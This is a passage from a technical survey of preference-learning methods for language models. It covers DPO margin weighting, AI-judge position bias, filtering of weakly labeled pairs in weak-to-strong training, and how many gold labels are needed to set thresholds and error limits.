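The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, converts margins into probabilities. If two answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

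$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} .$$

A confidence of 80% therefore corresponds to a reward margin of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, and a confidence of 60% to about 0.41. This conversion only works for rewards on a log-odds scale. A two-point gap on a ten-point scale can't be converted to a probability until someone fits a mapping to data.

There are two common ways to train on the verdicts. Developers can train a reward model to give the preferred answer $y^+$ a higher reward than the rejected answer $y^-$, with the loss $-\log\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))$. They then train the policy, the model that writes the answers, to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and applies the same loss to the policy's own margin:

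$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right], \qquad L = -\log\sigma(m) .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy's probability for an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Each pair therefore has a fixed margin from the judge and a margin from the policy, often called the implicit margin, that starts at zero and changes during training.

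### Correcting for the order of the answers

Judges tend to favor an answer because of its position. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) swapped the order of pairs of summaries and found that the largest of three PaLM 2 models chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs. The smallest did so on 56%, which is no better than the 50% expected from random picks.

Suppose the judge's log-odds for the first answer are $d + b$, where $d$ is its real preference and $b$ is a bonus for being shown first. If the answers swap places, the log-odds for the new first answer are $-d + b$. Half the difference between these log-odds is $d$, so combining both orders removes the position bias.

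The verdict changes with the order exactly when $|d|$ is smaller than $|b|$. Dropping verdicts that flip is therefore a margin filter with a threshold equal to $|b|$, the size of the judge's bias. If $b$ is 0.85, this drops every pair on which the judge's real confidence is below 70%. Averaging lets us choose the threshold. Neither method can fix a judge that answers almost at random, because half of its verdicts will be consistent by chance.

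Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to judge answers for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy averaged 43.5 across benchmarks when trained on separate scores, 41.5 when trained on pairwise scores averaged over both orders, and 34.0 before training.

### How much weight does a pair already get?

DPO already weights each pair by the policy's margin $m$, not the judge's. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives that the size of the update on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however sure the judge was. The weight falls to 0.2 when the policy's margin reaches 1.39 and rises to 0.8 when it reaches −1.39. DPO therefore updates less on pairs the policy has learned and more on pairs where the policy's margin contradicts the judge's label, including those the judge mislabeled.

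A soft label brings in the judge's confidence $q$ by changing the pull on the policy's margin to $q - \sigma(m)$. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, instead multiply the loss by $2q - 1$. This is the strength $s$ from the earlier signal calculation, so for a calibrated judge it is the best weight under that calculation's assumptions. The table compares the pulls toward the judge's preferred answer, with the policy's confidence defined as $\sigma(m)$:

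| Judge's confidence | Policy's confidence | Plain DPO | Soft label | Weight of $2q-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 55% | 80% | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

As with the earlier yes-or-no labels, the soft label and the weight have the same effect at first, but only the soft label keeps the policy's confidence at the judge's level.

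Soft labels need a calibrated judge. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), the judge reasoned before choosing, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Anthropic therefore limited them to 40–60%, which caps the target margin at 0.41 in log-odds. This is almost the opposite of a margin filter, because it stops large margins from counting for much more than moderate ones.

Weights can also depend on the policy's agreement with the label, as in small-loss selection. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures this agreement as $\tanh(m/2)$, which is close to −1 when the policy confidently contradicts the label. This measure is zero for every pair at the start of training, so it can't identify wrong labels yet.

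### An even preference or a mistaken judge?

A soft label near 50% is the right target if people are split over two answers. If the judge has instead failed to detect a clear difference, training on that label teaches the model that the answers are tied when they aren't, so it is better to drop the pair or give it little weight.

Large margins can also be misleading. Suppose the true margins and the judge's errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. When the judge reports a margin of 4, the true margin averages only 2, because half of the reported margin is error. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a margin of 4 to 98% confidence, but the judge has picked the better answer only 92% of the time, and a random rater would agree with it about 82% of the time. For a reported margin of 1, the formula gives 73%, but the judge is right about 64% of the time and a random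 rater would agree about 59% of the time. This judge's margins are good enough for ranking pairs but too large to use as soft labels.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulated both kinds of uncertainty. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and created noisy preferences in three ways: random flips, votes that follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and a judge whose scores contain random errors. They then trained a 770-million-parameter policy to write summaries and chat responses.

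At the same overall error rate, all three kinds of noise did similar harm, but filtering only helped with the last two. Keeping only pairs with a confidence of at least 0.8 removed more than half of the data and still improved the policy at every noise rate. A threshold of 0.99 left too few pairs and made the policy worse. Random flips are as common among large-margin pairs as small-margin ones, so filtering didn't make those labels more accurate.

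The experiment also suggests that filtering helps most when the judge is poor. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. But the filter used the size of the true margin, which a real judge can only estimate. The result therefore supports dropping close calls but doesn't show how well a judge can identify them.

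### Selecting pairs with a capable scorer

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, tested margins from real models on preference pairs already labeled by people or GPT-4. For each pair, they computed a margin from an 8-billion-parameter reward model and an implicit margin from a 3-billion-parameter model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs. A negative margin means the answer labeled as worse scored higher.

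The two margins were barely correlated, so Deng and colleagues combined them. They mapped each margin to a probability and calculated

$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)} .$$

Two probabilities of 0.7 combine to 0.84, while 0.9 and 0.2 combine to only 0.69, so a pair usually needs support from both scorers to rank highly. The formula assumes that the scorers' errors are independent.

For each method, they trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on 2,000 pairs. The figures are win rates, with GPT-4 judging:

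| Training pairs | Summaries (TL;DR) | Chat (HH) | Chat (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward model: large margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model: negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Small DPO model: large margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Small DPO model: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
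| Small DPO model: negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both combined: large margins | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six cases. Pairs with large margins did better than random in four of the six, but those the small model gave large margins did much worse than random on summaries. Pairs with negative margins did the most damage, which supports the rule in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) of dropping pairs whose rejected answer scores higher. That rule drops nothing if the same judge supplies both the labels and the margins, because a judge's margin for its own choice is never negative.

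For larger policies, selecting pairs with a single scorer has less advantage over using the full dataset. Deng and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on a tenth of each of two versions of UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. With scores adjusted for answer length, selecting pairs by the reward model's margins beat training on the full dataset by only 0.2 points on average. Selecting by the small DPO model's margins beat it by 0.9 points, and combining the two beat it by 2.4. A random tenth scored 5.0 points below the full dataset, so selecting pairs with either scorer alone made up for the loss of 90% of the data.

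Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, report much larger gains from filtering by the policy's own margin. They trained six copies of the policy on random halves of the data and measured each copy's DPO loss on the other half. A high loss means a low or negative implicit margin. Dropping the half of UltraFeedback with the highest loss raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. They decided how much data to keep after seeing results on the same test prompts, though with a different evaluator, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

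They argue that the dropped pairs are too hard for the policy, not mislabeled. In a test on a smaller dataset, reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help. But reversal only helps if more than half of those labels are wrong. If the answers are evenly matched and the labels are nearly random, about half are wrong both before and after reversal. The test therefore rules out mostly wrong labels, but not ties. A comparison of model sizes better supports the argument about difficulty. The best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter policy to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

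The exact threshold may matter little once the smallest margins are removed. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score answers from 0 to 6 for a Llama 3.1 8B policy. Varying the minimum margin from 1 to 5 changed the length-adjusted win rate by at most 2.4 points. Each setting had only one run, and no run went without a minimum, so the results suggest that the win rate is fairly flat across this range but don't show whether filtering improves it.

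### When the judge is weaker than the policy

The experiments of Afzali and colleagues are closer to weak-to-strong training. They trained a small judge on human preferences for 30% of the pairs and had it label the rest. They then kept the pairs with the largest margins and used them to train a bigger policy with DPO. OPT-125M judged for OPT-1.3B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B judged for Qwen2.5-7B. The scores show how often a separate reward model preferred the policy's answer to one from before DPO:

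| Policy | Data | Top 30% | Top 50% | Top 75% | All | Human labels | Weight of $2q-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Harmless | 72.3% | 67.9% | 67.7% | 67.4% | 66.2% | 72.9% |
| OPT | Helpful | 70.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.8% | 66.4% | 72.7% |
| OPT | Both | 67.7% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen | Harmless | 70.6% | 68.4% | 66.7% | 66.9% | 65.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen | Helpful | 58.7% | 55.2% | 51.5% | 52.3% | 54.4% | 70.8% |
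| Qwen | Both | 71.3% | 68.4% | 64.9% | 63.2% | 61.8% | 75.2% |

Keeping only the 30% of pairs with the largest margins beat keeping all pairs in all six cases, by an average of 3.3 points for OPT and 6.1 for Qwen. This is plausible because the judges agreed with people on only 63% to 69% of pairs. Under the signal formula, if 65% of all labels are correct, the top 30% provide more signal than the full set once their accuracy exceeds about 77%.

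Weighting scored higher still, and the form of the weight seems to matter. On Qwen, weighting by $q$, which never falls below 0.5, averaged 69.4%, while weighting by $2q - 1$, which falls to zero on ties, averaged 72.7%.

However, we should be cautious about comparing weighting with filtering. On the combined data, the policies trained on human labels score 64.4% and 61.8% in the filtering experiment, but 71.5% and 71.1% in another experiment with the same models. The weighted scores in the table also appear in that second experiment, so the filtered and weighted policies may come from different setups. The differences of 7 and 9 points are also larger than most of the gains, and every result is from a single run.

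The score may not be very sensitive to label quality either. Afzali and colleagues use as a baseline an earlier method that trains the weak judge differently. With that method, the Qwen judge agreed with people on only 52.6% of the combined data, barely better than chance. Yet the 7-billion-parameter policy trained on its labels scored 72.0%, slightly higher than with human labels. The policies also started from different fine-tuned models depending on the source of the labels, and the score only measures each policy's improvement over its own starting model.

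Weighting scored 7.5 points higher than this baseline for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, 10.0 higher at 3 billion and only 3.2 higher at 7 billion, but 0.8 lower at 14 billion. Larger policies may have had less room to improve on their starting point. The gains aren't clearly due to weighting, since the weighted runs also used a better judge.

A small model can also help by filtering labels it did not produce. Deng and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter scorer to select useful pairs for 8-billion-parameter policies, and its margins closely matched those of a 1-billion-parameter model. Gao, Li and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model's difficulty ranking helped a 7-billion-parameter policy, though less than the policy's own ranking did.

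### Do large margins only teach obvious differences?

An answer can win by a large margin because it is longer, better formatted or not a refusal. A policy trained on such pairs might learn those features but little about choosing between two good answers.

Some evidence supports this concern. He and colleagues compared pairs whose scores differed by 1 point, by 2 or 3, and by at least 4, on a scale from 0 to 9. The middle group did best, beating the small-gap group by 1.3 points and the large-gap group by 5.4. When the gap is at least 4, the rejected answer can score no higher than 5, so many of these comparisons were probably easy.

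The quality of the preferred answer seems to matter more than the margin. With the mix of margins held fixed, training on pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 beat training on pairs where it scored 6 or less by 9.4 points. When He and colleagues added their selection rules one at a time, selecting for moderate margins added 0.45 points and selecting for high scores added 1.4. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise argues that large contrasts help mainly because they bring in better preferred answers.

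This casts doubt on the common practice of pairing the best answer with the worst, which *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing with scores from gpt-oss-120b. The best answer may provide most of the benefit, in which case a less extreme rejected answer could work as well or better. *P²-DPO* (2026) keeps only the pairs whose margins under the reference model fall in the middle 95%.

Policies can also learn to distinguish answers by which model wrote them. He et al. got an average score of 29.4 when the policy's own answers appeared on both sides of the comparison. The score fell to 23.4 when all the preferred answers came from the policy and all the rejected ones from other models, and to 15.9 when this was reversed. A margin filter could create a similar imbalance if the judge favors one model's style. Tsai et al. accepted a smaller margin when the policy's answer beat GPT-4o's,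 because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. Accepting only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won lowered the length-adjusted win rate by about 6 points.

Longer answers explain only part of the gain from filtering. Adjusting for length reduces the gains reported by Gao, Li and colleagues from 16.4 and 9.8 points to 12.0 and 6.7. For the combined margins of Deng and colleagues, it reduces the gain over the full dataset from 3.8 points to 2.4. Filtering also doesn't always make answers longer. When Deng and colleagues repeatedly trained a Llama 3 8B policy on its own answers, using a quarter of the pairs made the final answers 3% shorter and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%.

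Keeping pairs with small judge margins wouldn't necessarily teach the policy much about them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO rarely reverses a policy's ranking of two answers and mostly widens the policy's margin on pairs it already ranks correctly. Overall win rates can't show whether keeping the close pairs helps with hard comparisons, because a policy could improve on easy comparisons while getting worse at hard ones. A better test would use pairs with small judge margins on which careful human raters agree.

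Comparing the judge's margin with the policy's is one way to avoid training on obvious differences. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) select pairs for which the judge's margin is much larger than the policy's current one. This drops pairs that the judge scores almost equally, as well as obvious pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The method beat selection by either margin alone across several models and training objectives. But if the judge is weak, a large gap can also mean that the policy is right and the judge is confidently wrong.

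## How much gain survives without gold labels to set the threshold?

Most of the gains reported so far depended on gold labels, often to choose the threshold. A developer who has to rely on weak labels may have few or no gold labels for the task. In the one set of experiments that allows an estimate, a threshold chosen without seeing results on the target task would have kept about 63% of the best threshold's gain overall, with the share on individual tasks ranging from none to all.

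### Where gold labels enter

Weak-to-strong experiments use gold labels to score the student and often to train the supervisor. Researchers may also use gold labels to train a reliability score, estimate how many weak labels are wrong, tune the threshold, decide when to stop training, or choose which result to report. The last use is easy to overlook, but researchers who try eight thresholds and report the best test score have tuned on the test set.

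| Method | Gold labels needed to run it | How the published results set its options |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency filter (Guo and Yang) | None | Median cut-off, chosen "empirically" |
| Agreement filter (Shi and colleagues) | None | Best threshold on the test set |
| Auxiliary confidence loss (Burns and colleagues) | None | Tuning on 8 of the 22 language datasets |
| Confidence-adaptive loss (Xu and colleagues) | None | Best of four settings |
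| Retraining on confident examples (Liu and colleagues) | None | Search over up to 14 settings |
| Co-teaching (Han and colleagues) | Enough to estimate the noise rate | True noise rate |
| Reliability network (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | A labeled set to train the network | Gold labels also set how many weak labels to keep, except in chess |

Most of these methods can therefore run without gold labels, but their published results show how well they work with good settings. On multiple-choice questions, for example, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many weak labels as the supervisor had gotten right, up to 2,000. The comparison between selection methods is fair because they all kept the same number of labels. However, a developer without gold labels would have to guess that number.

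Burns and colleagues checked their methods against gold labels many times during development, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. A developer could similarly tune a filter on tasks that have gold labels and use the same settings on a task that has none.

### The cost of a poor threshold

There may be no published weak-to-strong experiment that directly compares a threshold chosen without gold labels with the best threshold for the same student. We can make a rough estimate from the sweeps of Shi and colleagues. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, the best threshold gained 5.08 points over no filter. The worst threshold between 50% and 80% gained 3.79 points, or 75% as much. On MATH, a poor choice cost more:

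| Gain over no filter, in points | Best threshold | Worst from 50% to 80% | Average from 30% to 90% | Threshold borrowed from the other rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 5.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 7.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Deepseek, GSM8K | 8.7 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Deepseek, MATH | 4.4 | −1.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The average is the gain we would expect from picking a threshold at random. The last column uses whichever threshold had the highest total gain in the other three rows, which was 40% for Llama 3 on MATH and 70% for the rest. Summed over the four rows, each approach keeps about 63% of the best thresholds' gain.

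The real loss may be smaller, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, the differences between thresholds from 30% to 90% could be entirely noise, in which case the choice among them would make no difference. Four rows are also too few to predict how a borrowed threshold would perform on a new task. Shi and colleagues say that good thresholds vary significantly across tasks, and they leave automatic selection to future work.

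Shi and colleagues' second round of training, in which the student answers the discarded questions, seems to make the first threshold less important. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, the gain after this round at the worst first threshold from 50% to 80% was 88% of the gain at the best. However, the new answers need a threshold too, and these figures are probably for the best of several. When Shi and colleagues added the new answers without filtering, accuracy fell in three of four cases and stayed the same in the other. With Deepseek, a third round improved on the second at only two of the six thresholds tested.

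### Stopping on weak labels

Training for too long can also lose part of the gain, as the student starts to copy the supervisor's mistakes. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment according to gold labels raised the PGR of Burns and colleagues' students by 15 points over training to the end. Stopping when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaked raised it by about 5 points, a third of the improvement possible with gold labels.

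The 15 points are probably a slight overestimate, because Burns and colleagues took the highest point on a noisy test curve. Their main language results used weak labels to decide when to stop, so those results don't include this advantage. The stopping point mattered less with the auxiliary confidence loss, so resisting the supervisor's errors can also reduce the need for gold labels.

### Would it be better to train on the gold labels?

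A developer who has enough gold labels to tune a filter could train on them instead. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weaker Than You Think* on eight English datasets whose weak labels mostly came from simple rules. Published results for methods that use such data often relied on thousands of gold validation labels, even though the methods appear to need only weak labels.

Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels with four more elaborate methods, which reweighted the labels, corrected them, or trained the model partly on its own predictions. All five used RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained language model. The experiment varied how each method chose its settings and stopping point:

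- With gold validation labels, every method was more accurate than the weak labels.
- With weak validation labels, the methods barely beat the weak labels and did no better than with random settings.

The methods needed few gold labels. Performance usually leveled off at about 30 labels per class, or about 200 labeled sentences when the task was finding names in text.

But it was usually better to train on those labels. Zhu and colleagues compared direct training on gold labels with COSINE, one of the best of the elaborate methods, which used the same labels only for validation. With 10 gold labels per class, direct training with LoRA, which updates only a small number of added parameters, did better on three of the four text classification datasets. COSINE did better with fewer than five per class. On one of the name-finding datasets, direct training needed 400 gold sentences to do better,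 but that was only 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled sentences. Direct training used fixed settings and a fixed number of steps, so it needed no validation labels.

Ordinary fine-tuning on all the weak labels and then on the gold labels did about as well as the more elaborate methods or better, even when those methods were also followed by fine-tuning on the gold labels. With 50 gold labels per class, though, adding weak labels improved on gold labels alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

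These results may understate how well a strong student can learn from weak labels. When Zhu and colleagues used models pretrained on much less text, the models fitted the wrong labels sooner, so more pretraining should help a student avoid learning its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues used weak labels to decide when to stop training, and their students still usually beat their supervisors on language tasks. The finding that nothing works without gold validation labels therefore doesn't fully apply to weak-to-strong training.

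The advice to train on the gold labels probably carries over when the student already knows the task and so needs few examples. Chess is an exception. In the experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues described earlier, two students trained on 5,000 gold-labeled puzzles solved at most 4% of the test puzzles. A few thousand gold labels would be more useful in chess for choosing among a much larger set of weak labels.

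It also matters which questions have gold labels. Zhu and colleagues found that the two-step method performed best when around 50% of the gold labels agreed with the weak ones, and substantially worse when more than 70% did. If a supervisor is right 90% of the time, a random sample of gold labels will agree with it on about 90% of questions. A developer might therefore learn more by getting gold labels for questions on which the student and supervisor disagree. But the developer couldn't use those labels to estimate the overall error rate, because they wouldn't be a random sample.

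### How many gold labels does tuning take?

Semi-supervised learning had a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, researchers often trained with 4,000 gold labels but tuned their methods on 5,000 more. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, asked whether a realistically small validation set would be enough. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of $n$ independent results is likely to be from its true value:

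$$P\left(|\text{measured error} - \text{true error}| < p\right) > 1 - 2e^{-2np^2} .$$

To be 95% sure that the measured error is within one percentage point of the true error, we need about 18,400 validation examples, which is a worst-case figure. The usual normal approximation gives about 5,200 for a model with a 16% error rate, still more than the number of training labels.

Comparing two models is easier on the same examples, because they tend to get many of the same examples wrong. Oliver and colleagues checked this with models trained on 1,000 gold labels from SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation images, but with 100, the differences between methods were smaller than the noise, even when every method used the same images.

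The same arithmetic applies to comparing thresholds. Suppose that on 20% of questions, exactly one of two students is right. We need about 8,000 gold labels for a one-point difference in accuracy to be twice its standard error, but only about 80 for a ten-point difference. A small gold set can therefore rule out a threshold that is much worse than the others, but it can't find the best of several good ones.

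*Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) reports that tuning on a small validation set of gold labels improved test performance on all four of its datasets. This is consistent with Oliver and colleagues' findings, because it is easier to avoid poor settings than to rank good ones.

*DMT* (2020) tuned on only 200 CIFAR-10 images. To get more information from each image, it scored a correct answer by the probability the model gave it, instead of counting it as 1. This can help separate similar settings, but it also rewards confidence. A student that is right on 160 images with 95% confidence scores 76%, while one that is right on 164 images with 85% confidence scores about 70%. This is a problem when comparing filters with soft labels or different loss functions, since these can change a student's confidence without changing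 its accuracy.

### Rules that need no gold labels

The simplest rule is to keep a fixed share of the labels. Guo and Yang keep the more consistent half and report no results for other shares, so we can't tell how close half is to the best share. Half is a poor choice if the supervisor is very good or very bad. For hard yes-or-no labels with random errors, the earlier signal formula implies that keeping half can't help once the supervisor is right more than about 85% of the time. If the supervisor is right on only 11% of questions, as Deepseek's was on MATH, at most 23% of the kept labels can be correct.

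Another option is to keep only labels on which all of the supervisor's answers agree. This rule gets stricter as more answers are sampled, so choosing the number of answers amounts to choosing a threshold. If a supervisor gives its usual answer 90% of the time, that answer will be unanimous on 81% of questions with two samples, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Shi and colleagues swept over thresholds and found that requiring all ten answers to match was worse than every looser threshold in all three cases for which they report it. Unanimous answers can also be wrong when the supervisor's errors are systematic, because it may repeat the same mistake every time.

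A mixture model fitted to the student's losses, as in DivideMix, sets the threshold by splitting the losses into a low group and a high group. If the student has already learned the supervisor's errors, the groups may separate easy questions from hard ones instead of correct labels from wrong ones.

Some methods need only the noise rate, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing it might let such methods work without other gold labels. The supervisor's average confidence gives a rough estimate, but a small random sample of gold labels is safer. If 19% of weak labels are wrong, a developer can use 100 gold labels to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 4 points, without training a student for each threshold.

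Finally, a developer can train several students and keep the one that agrees best with held-out weak labels. This works if the supervisor's errors are random. For yes-or-no questions with a fraction $e$ of the weak labels wrong,

$$\text{agreement} = e + (1-2e)\times\text{accuracy} .$$

If $e$ is 19%, a one-point difference in accuracy becomes a 0.62-point difference in agreement, but the better student still scores higher. Detecting the smaller difference requires more validation labels, but weak labels are easy to obtain.

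Systematic errors can reverse the order. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 validation labels are correct, 100 are scattered errors, and 100 are errors from a misleading rule. Two students both answer 95% of the first 900 questions correctly. On the last 100, one student gets 90 right, while the other has learned the rule and gets only 10 right:

| Student | Accuracy | Agreement with weak labels |
|---|---|---|
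| Resists the misleading rule | 94.5% | 77.5% |
| Has learned the misleading rule | 86.5% | 85.5% |

Validation on weak labels would choose the worse student by eight points. This may be why such validation failed for Zhu and colleagues, whose labels mostly came from simple rules, but helped a little to decide when to stop training for Burns and colleagues, whose supervisors made errors that are harder to imitate.

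The comparison also has to use the same validation questions for every threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, a perfect student would agree with 81% of all the weak labels but 95% of those that pass the strict threshold. If we filtered the validation set along with the training set, the strict threshold would look 14 points better without improving the student.

### Setting an error limit

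With a random sample of gold labels from the pool to be filtered, a developer can choose a threshold that limits the share of wrong labels. The rule of Uzunoğlu and colleagues computes an upper bound on that share for each threshold $\theta$:

$$U(\theta) = \hat r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(\theta)}} .$$

$n(\theta)$ is the number of gold-labeled examples that pass the threshold, $\hat r(\theta)$ is the share of their weak labels that are wrong, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The chosen threshold is the lowest one whose bound is within the limit. For a limit of 10% at 95% confidence, about 150 gold-labeled examples must pass if none of their weak labels are wrong, or about 600 if 5% are wrong.

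Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried this on chess with 3,000 gold-labeled puzzles, a 10% limit on the share of wrong labels, and 90% confidence. The rule chose a threshold of 0.895 on their learned reliability score, which kept 16.1% of the remaining puzzles, and fewer than 10% of the kept labels were wrong. About 474 of the gold-labeled puzzles passed the threshold, which made the square-root term 4.9 percentage points. Since the rule met the 10% limit, at most about 5% of the weak labels on those gold-labeled puzzles were wrong.

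This bound is valid only for a single threshold chosen in advance. The rule was applied to about 3,000 thresholds, so one could have passed by luck. The standard correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, which raises the square-root term for 474 puzzles to 10.4 points, more than the limit itself. No threshold passed with this correction, and the lowest bound was 15.1%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore report the uncorrected result. They suggest either testing only about 100 thresholds or choosing the threshold on one part of the gold labels and checking it on another.

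A tighter bound might also solve the problem. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for results varying less when errors are rare. With an exact binomial calculation, a 10% limit at 95% confidence requires only 29 examples with no errors, or about 120 if 5% are errors. For 474 puzzles, this calculation would allow 22 errors even with the full correction, almost as many as the 24 that the uncorrected rule allows.

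Keeping only 16.1% of the labels also requires a large weakly labeled set. The chess students learned very little from fewer than 10,000 puzzles, and keeping 10,000 would require about 62,000 weakly labeled ones. The test measured only the purity of the labels, not the accuracy of a student trained on them.

The developer still has to choose the error limit, and a low one isn't always best. In the example of 10,000 questions, a 10% limit would keep only the 95% group, even though keeping the 75% group as well gives a stronger signal.

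Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, studied a similar rule for building datasets. A model trains on some human labels, and a separate set of human labels determines the confidence above which the model can label examples itself. People then label some of the remaining examples, the model retrains, and the process repeats. The table shows the results with and without a safety margin on the estimated error:

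| Dataset and error limit | Gold validation labels | Error, no margin | Share labeled, no margin | Error, with margin | Share labeled, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 1% | 100 | 3.1% | 71% | 3.1% | 71% |
| Synthetic, 1% | 2,000 | 1.3% | 97% | 0.5% | 97% |
| Movie reviews, 5% | 200 | 4.8% | 83% | 2.3% | 68% |
| Movie reviews, 5% | 1,000 | 4.7% | 93% | 1.6% | 70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 4,000 | 13.9% | 0.7% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
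| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 10,000 | 13.4% | 44% | 9.0% | 32% |

Without a margin, the average error exceeded the limit on two of the three datasets, even with the most validation labels. The margin fixed this when there were enough labels, but on movie reviews it was stricter than necessary and left more examples unlabeled.

Tiny-ImageNet needed so many labels partly because it has 200 classes, each with its own threshold. With 2,000 validation labels, or about ten per class, the system labeled nothing. Separate thresholds can protect rare classes from a filter, but they greatly increase the number of gold labels needed. Vishwakarma and colleagues also show that the number of validation labels needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated excess error, so halving the tolerance requires four times as many labels.

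A frozen weak supervisor also lacks the advantage of repeated retraining. In one of their examples, the classes form two concentric circles and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. A single model could label about 25% of the points within the error limit, while retraining on the remaining points let the system label nearly all of them. Filtering a frozen supervisor's answers is closer to using a single model.

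Both rules also require the gold labels to be a random sample of the examples being filtered. If people can't reliably judge a task, gold labels may exist only for its easier questions. A threshold set on those questions could meet the limit there but let through many more errors on the hard ones.
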